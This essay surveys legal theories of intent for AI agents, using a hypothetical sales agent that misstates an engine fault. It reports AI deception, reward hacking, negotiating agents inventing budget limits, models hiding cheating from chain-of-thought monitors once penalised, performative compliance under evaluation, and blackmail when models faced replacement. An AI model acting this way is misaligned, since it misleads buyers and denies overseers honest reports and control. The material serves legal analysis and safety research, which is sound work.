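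In the van example, an investigator could try to tell these explanations apart by rerunning the sale, this time letting the agent learn that the buyer has already committed to paying $20,000 whatever the engine's condition. An agent that lied to raise the price would no longer have a reason to lie, while one that copied a stock phrase from other advertisements would probably repeat it. An agent that overlooked the service record would also repeat the phrase, but it would not mention the crack when the owner asked about repairs. No court can rerun a human salesman's sale in this way. The investigator would need the same model, instructions and files, and enough runs to allow for chance.

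### Intent as a tool

Gervais and Nay try to avoid the question of what inner states an agent has. They argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a property of minds. In their view, a court should ask whether treating an agent's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular rule, which it might in tort but not in criminal law.

They would have courts weigh five factors:

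- how far the agent chose its own means
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- how opaque it is
- how risky or vulnerable the setting is

Initiative and persistence are evidence of purpose. The other factors are mostly reasons to hold somebody liable. Opacity is the strangest factor, because the less anyone can discover about why the agent acted, the stronger the case for calling the act intentional. Treating opacity this way might be a sensible rule against companies that profit from systems they cannot explain, but it imputes intent, much as Ayres and Balkin's presumption does.

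The philosopher John Searle held that a computer's states have meaning only because people give it to them, as they do to ink on a page. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required intent to be original, and that corporate intent is derivative too. But corporate intent comes from employees, and no human in the van case had the relevant knowledge. Dennett went further and argued that human purposes are also derived, from natural selection, and are no less real for it. Anyone who rejects Dennett's argument can still accept Gervais and Nay's proposal, but only as a way of imputing intent.

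They also report two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system while the environment produced failures such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded more often when all four types of failure were active than when the failures were mild, apparently because it abandoned the broken tools and started over with a different approach.

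In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One was told to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. They reached agreement every time. They also made extreme opening offers, invented budget limits and claimed cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

Gervais and Nay see this as the kind of steady, adaptable conduct from which courts infer purpose. But the experimenters had given the coding agent its goal, so those trials mainly show that it kept following an instruction when the work became difficult. Only the negotiations bear on fraud, which depends on whether an agent chose a falsehood as a means. Even there, the invented budget is ambiguous, because the agent playing the customer had no real budget to misstate. The van agent, by contrast, had a service record that contradicted what it wrote.

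Gervais and Nay report no human baseline. Jurors can infer intent from persistence because they know how people behave when they mean something and when they do not. Without a comparison, it is unclear whether the same signs are as informative about agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering. This weakens the evidence, although Gervais and Nay present it as a further example of machine autonomy. It is often a matter of judgement whether an agent has changed its goal or only its method, so a blind check by people would make the finding of no goal changes more convincing. Nay also heads Norm Ai, which sells legal infrastructure for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in courts and businesses taking this subject seriously.

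The basic finding is still plausible, and the agent in the Medicare case was similarly persistent. Its persistence suggests that its purpose was to get data, but does not show that it knew its access was unauthorised.

### Back to the people

Gervais and Nay reject machine guilt because they think punishment makes sense only for someone whom others can meaningfully blame. They argue that an agent's conduct should instead count against the people who built or deployed it. In tort, a court that treated the van agent's false statement as intentional could hold a dealership vicariously liable for fraud, which would close the gap left by a negligence standard. In criminal law, they would ask whether a human consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and would let courts treat a refusal to run available stress tests as a sign of wilful blindness. Neither finding would be enough to convict the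 van's owner of theft by deception, which requires a purpose to deceive.

European regulators have also separated a system's purpose from its makers' intentions. The EU's AI Act bans certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission says the ban can cover a system that learned during training to manipulate people, even if no human intended it to. The companies responsible for the system bear the penalty, not the system itself.

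Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also use an agent's characteristics as evidence against people. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. Rewarding a model for bypassing copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer intended to infringe, whereas rewarding it for holding users' attention whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence.

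In the van case, applying the intent proxy would probably reveal nothing unlawful, because the owner asked for the best price and, as far as anyone knows, the developer never rewarded lying. Foresight looks more promising. When a system has logged a risk, Mukherjee and Chang compare its developer to a drug company whose own trials predicted a side effect. The comparison is fair for tests the developer ran before release, but less fair for a log entry the agent wrote months later while working for somebody else. They also count what a model learned from its training data as a form of foresight. Since that data covers much of the internet, a developer could be on notice of almost any harm unless courts limited the idea, and Mukherjee and Chang leave those limits for courts to develop.

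*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a numerical score. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence, then average the ratings and assign one of five levels. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, even though a complete lack of foresight would normally rule out knowledge of consequences. The score also describes a system rather than an act, so the van agent would get the same score whether it lied or told the truth.

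Chiappetta and Mahari call the score an unvalidated proposal and intend it as a guide to oversight. It makes more sense for that purpose. A dealership could require human approval for messages from a high-scoring agent, or limit the agent's memory and planning to lower its score. A court judging one sale would need something closer to the "intention quotient" that Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes in *Towards Responsible AI* for analysing a system's behaviour after it has caused harm.

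### What chimpanzees can teach prosecutors

Researchers have read too much into behaviour before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams thought they had taught apes to use language, and the chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, find similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with human wishes. They criticise its reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, weak theory, and use of words such as "pretending" that presuppose a mind. They attribute these faults partly to people's readiness to take the intentional stance.

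In one study of models that cheated at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the moves may simply have been bad. Other researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut down, then treated its failure to shut down as alarming. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers there too, the researchers may have found only that contradictory instructions produce inconsistent behaviour.

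A prosecutor whose only evidence was the instruction to get the best price and the false sentence about the engine could make the same mistake. But Summerfield and colleagues do not reject functional explanations. They say it may be reasonable to infer intentional states from behaviour, but they want the evidence to rule out simpler explanations. Ward's interventions are one way to do this, and a rerun of the van sale would need a comparison with a van whose engine was sound.

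They also compare a language model to an actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster without sharing the character's desires. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's general character from one performance, but it is a weaker defence in a real sale. A confidence trickster who plays a wealthy heir still means to take his victim's money, and the buyer of the van does not know that the model is playing a role. If the role determines what the agent writes to him, the role's goals help explain his loss, whether or not the model has any goals outside it. But a model may play different roles under different instructions, so an investigator should test it with the owner's actual instruction and the van's service record, not with an invented story about a crooked dealer.

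## How law-following AI proposals would establish an agent's mental state

Rerunning the sale of the van might show a court why the agent wrote a false sentence, but only after the buyer has paid for a van with a broken engine. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents designed to refuse to write such a sentence, at least in high-stakes settings such as government work. Building or testing such an agent requires deciding what counts as breaking the law, which for most crimes includes a mental state. If an agent cannot know that a statement is false, it cannot commit fraud, so an agent that misled every buyer would still count as law-following.

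### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which owe legal duties and can take actions that the law treats as their own, but need not have any rights. Legal systems already do the reverse for young children, protecting them while imposing few duties on them. In their view, an entity can owe duties once it can reason about them and change its behaviour accordingly. If a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to retract.

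O'Keefe and colleagues defend a functional account of intent, but their proposal does not depend on it. They ask which way of inferring or imputing mental states would best protect human life, liberty and the rule of law, whatever the truth about machine minds. They accept that the best approach could be to attribute no mental states at all, though they expect scholars to find something better. This is a sensible way to choose a design target, but it is riskier in a fraud trial, where a rule that imputes knowledge for good social reasons could make an owner liable for fraud when the agent had only made a mistake.

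At a workshop on the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025, the organisers polled participants on two approaches to attributing mental states. Realists try to find the mental state that the subject actually experiences. Interpretivists, who often draw on Dennett's intentional stance, choose whichever state best explains the subject's behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants split evenly between the two for humans, while most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI, though many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all. The poll left out the functional account, which lies between the two, although finding intent by examining a model's computations requires something like it.

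### What went into the model

The simplest option is to rely on outward signs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a possible rule that an AI system knows any information it is given while running. They compare this to the rule that a company has notice of what is in its records. The rule might also cover facts that developers teach a model in later, specialised training, or that appear often in its original training data.

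In the van case, a court could apply the rule using the agent's logs. The agent knew about the crack if the software had loaded the service record into the text the model was processing when it wrote to the buyer, but not if the record was in a folder the agent never opened. The rule has the advantage that a judge could apply it without any theory of machine minds.

But the rule would also treat an agent as knowing a line on page 400 of a long file, even if that line had no effect on anything the agent wrote. And a dealership could get around the rule by keeping service records away from its agents, which could then truthfully tell every buyer that they knew of no faults. To prevent this, courts would have to treat withholding the records as wilful blindness by the dealership, or legislators would have to require sellers to give their agents the records.

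To establish intent, O'Keefe and colleagues would look at the principal's instructions and the developer's training methods, since developers train models to follow instructions. An instruction to get the best price, for example, shows only a lawful aim. If the developer had trained the model to be honest, that would help the agent's owner in court about as much as a code of conduct helps a company whose employee has broken it.

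### The agent's own account

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they act. Suppose the van agent had written that the record showed a cracked block, that the buyer would pay less if he knew, and that it would therefore say there were no known faults. Few jurors would need more evidence of its intent. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this kind of text to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why.

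A chain of thought that never mentions the crack is much harder to interpret. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating the absence of guilty thoughts as innocence, and later experiments support this warning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and studied the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

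Other results are more encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation. A model that can do a task only by working through it in text has trouble hiding what it is doing, while a model that doesn't need the text may write something that doesn't reveal what it is doing, or write nothing at all.

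The agent could have written the false sentence about the van without an elaborate plan, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention deceiving the buyer would be weak evidence that the agent didn't intend to. It would be stronger evidence if the agent had spent two weeks steering the buyer away from mechanics. Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so a court would need figures for the model that sold the van.

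Baker and colleagues also penalised their model for writing about cheating. The model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. This is a serious problem for the law-following proposal, because if courts treat chains of thought as evidence of intent, developers have a reason to train models to leave that evidence out. Legislators could ban such training, much as they ban the destruction of documents, but a developer might also train a model to do this by accident.

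Explanations an agent gives afterwards deserve even less trust. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied what it had done.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research might one day provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. O'Keefe and colleagues hope it could show whether a model foresaw a consequence (relevant to knowledge) and whether it treated that consequence as a reason to act (relevant to intent). They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who has challenged researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records what an AI believes and wants over time.

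Researchers can already do a little of this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a calculation it could not do, after a user had suggested an answer. The model wrote out steps as if it had calculated the result, but internally it had worked backwards from the user's answer. A court would want to know this kind of thing about the sentence on the engine. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

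In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. Where lies are rare, a flag alone would still be weak evidence that a message is a lie. Suppose a dealership's agents send 10,000 messages, of which ten are lies. At those rates the detector would flag nearly all the lies and about 100 honest messages, so any one flagged message would have about a one in eleven chance of being a lie. The chance would be much higher for a flagged message that also contradicts the service record. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not think the detector was a robust enough defence against deception.

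Goals are harder to find than single lies, and finding them depends a good deal on access to the model and its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. The van's buyer would be in the same position unless a court ordered the developer to give his experts that access.

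### Weighing everything together

O'Keefe and colleagues suspect that the best approach in hard cases is to let a judge or jury consider all of this evidence together. They follow Diamantis's proposal for corporations, in which each side gives its account of the circumstances of a corporate act and the jury infers the most likely state of mind. The buyer's lawyer would point to the open service record and the higher price, while the other side might show that the agent had used the same phrase about forty other vans, most of them sound.

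This is close to what juries do with human defendants, and it avoids relying too heavily on any one weak source. But O'Keefe and colleagues would have the jury decide whether the agent had an "objectively unreasonable attitude" to legal constraints and other people's rights. A jury could find that it did because it was reckless about checking its facts, without finding that it knew about the crack, so juries in fraud cases would need a narrower question.

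It is also unclear who would argue for the agent, since its owner and developer may each have reasons to blame it or each other. Some workshop participants thought an agent accused of breaking the law might need procedural rights, such as a right to counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that agents may need some rights if they are to have duties.

### Can jurors judge a machine?

The law professor Erin Sheley objects to Diamantis's method because she thinks jurors' intuitions about the link between conduct and mental states are unreliable for entities that aren't human. Experiments on lay judgment suggest that people easily ascribe mental states to machines, though those judgments may not be accurate.

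In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story varied whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether people fell ill. Participants ascribed roughly the same knowledge and desire to the human, the company and the robot. When participants could rate the more cautious statement that Jarvis "had information", they did not favour it any more for the robot than for the human.

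When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed it when nobody was hurt. Their ratings of its knowledge showed signs of the same pattern. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after harm occurs, people look for a human who is responsible. Since trials usually follow harm, jurors might underestimate what an AI agent knew.

The main limitation of the van scenario is that Stuart and Kneer told participants whether Jarvis knew. Participants did not have to infer knowledge from a log or a false statement, which is the difficult part of a trial.

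Later experiments with other stories have had mixed results. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacked bank accounts, varying how much of the plan came from its user. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

| What the user asked for | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Foresight: AI | Foresight: user |
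|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking banks | 47.4 | 86.7 | 51.9 | 81.0 |
| Make money (the AI chose hacking) | 73.7 | 49.7 | 68.9 | 42.3 |
| Neither (the AI chose the goal and the means) | 73.2 | 49.4 | 69.3 | 41.3 |

The middle row closely resembles the van case, and people there blamed the AI more than the user. But the foresight ratings are worrying because people thought the AI foresaw less when the user had ordered the crime, even though it hacked the banks in every version. They may have decided whom to blame first and then adjusted their view of foresight to fit.

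The same problem arises when jurors judge people. In the *Contrasting Guilty Minds* experiments, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone acted "knowingly" when their instructions also mentioned "recklessly". In an AI case, a judge could reduce these effects by asking jurors to decide, before they hear how much the buyer lost, whether the record influenced the agent's message.

### Offences without a guilty mind

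If none of these methods works, O'Keefe and colleagues would rewrite the offences. Their example, which closely resembles the van case, is deceptive business practice under the Model Penal Code. A person commits this offence by making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, if they know it is false or are reckless about it. Lawmakers could drop the mental element for AI agents and call the new offence "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to mark the difference.

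A developer could test for this offence by comparing an agent's messages with the facts. But an agent that passed on a garage's honest mistake would fail this test, so a cautious developer might build agents that refuse to describe vehicles at all. The test also doesn't work when an act is illegal only because of its purpose, as with the split bank withdrawals.

Another version would find a breach if a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. The van agent fails this test because a reasonable seller with the service record would expect the buyer to overpay. Including the agent's abilities makes the test stricter, because someone who could read a vehicle's whole history in a second would have little excuse for not doing so. It would be a good rule for designing agents, though it shares the difficulties of other reasonable-agent baselines. Lawmakers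 would still have to settle separately whether the buyer has a claim for fraud.

### As if human, or bound in its own right

Lawmakers must also choose what it means to say that an agent broke a law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, distinguishes two answers. Under the Fictive Approach, the statement means that a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Under the Actual Approach, the law binds the agent itself, and the agent can violate it as a person can.

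The Fictive Approach is easier to adopt because it needs no new legal category. It probably also matches what people mean when they say a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers can similarly call an immune king's act unlawful by asking what would follow if he were not immune.

O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach in at least some cases, mainly because agents may soon do things that no human could. An agent selling a hundred vans might copy itself, negotiate with every buyer at once and erase its own memory of the service records. It is not much help to ask what a human who did that would have known. The Fictive Approach also can't apply a law written only for AI agents, because no human could break it. And vicarious liability requires a wrong, which an agent can commit only if it actually owes a duty.

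The last argument is weaker than the others, since lawmakers can make someone liable for fictive wrongs by passing a law. Rhode Island's bill H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have done this for developers of the largest models. A developer would have been liable, however careful it had been, if its model injured someone other than the user through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in "an adult human of sound mind". This would have applied only if the user neither intended the conduct nor could have anticipated it. State senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, said the legislation was about accidental harm, according to What's Up Newp (2025).

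Under the bill, the court presumes that an AI system had the relevant mental state if a person who acted as the system did in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer may rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems are incapable of mental states. In the van case, the developer could use logs to show that the agent never opened the service record. This compromise is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the party best able to examine the model.

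The van's buyer might still have lost under H 5224, because the bill covered only the kinds of harm that support an ordinary negligence claim, and his loss was purely financial. A House committee held the bill for further study in February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025). A successor, H 8052, drops the limits on type of harm and model size but keeps the presumption (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026). It was referred to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2026 (FastDemocracy, *HB 8052*, 2026).

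### Obedience that lasts only as long as the test

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that the legal half of the proposal is workable. Spain already allows claimants to sue investment funds that are not legal persons, and British unit trusts have a similar status. An AI agent could likewise have a fund set aside to pay fines and damages.

She is much less confident that developers can make agents obey the law reliably. She cites Anthropic's tests of 16 models in simulated companies. Every model did something harmful, such as blackmail, in at least some runs when it faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. She fears "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law during evaluation and breaks it once oversight weakens.

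If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, its honesty in a rerun of the van sale proves little about its intent unless it cannot tell the rerun from a real sale. But in some of Anthropic's tests, the models acknowledged a rule in their chains of thought and then chose to break it. Human defendants rarely leave such clear evidence of knowledge, although Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms of contrived scenarios apply to these tests too.

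### Who ends up with the blame

Critics at the workshop worried that treating agents as legal actors would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this approach more accurately describes the role of developers and principals, who create and direct a new kind of actor and should have a duty to make it follow the law.

Experiments partly support the critics. In research by the psychologist Minjoo Joo, summarised in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants blamed an AI system more, and the company less, when they saw the system as having a more human-like mind. But when Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story, people saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. That reduced the user's share of responsibility but not the AI's.

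Barring jurors from blaming AI systems may not help victims either. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving AI. About 36% assigned some to the AI system. The researchers then told all the jurors that the system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the company that had deployed it. Some of those jurors had scaled up everyone else's share proportionally, but in 27% of cases the user or victim received more blame than that would have given them.

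Treating AI agents as legal actors could help or hurt victims' chances of compensation, depending on who pays for the agents' wrongs. Suppose a jury finds a dealership's AI agent 60% responsible for a buyer's $8,000 loss and the dealership 40%, in a state where each party pays only its own share. If the agent has no money, the buyer recovers $3,200. Nguyen and colleagues note that an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's entire share. If the dealership is liable for its agent in the same way, the buyer recovers all $8,000.
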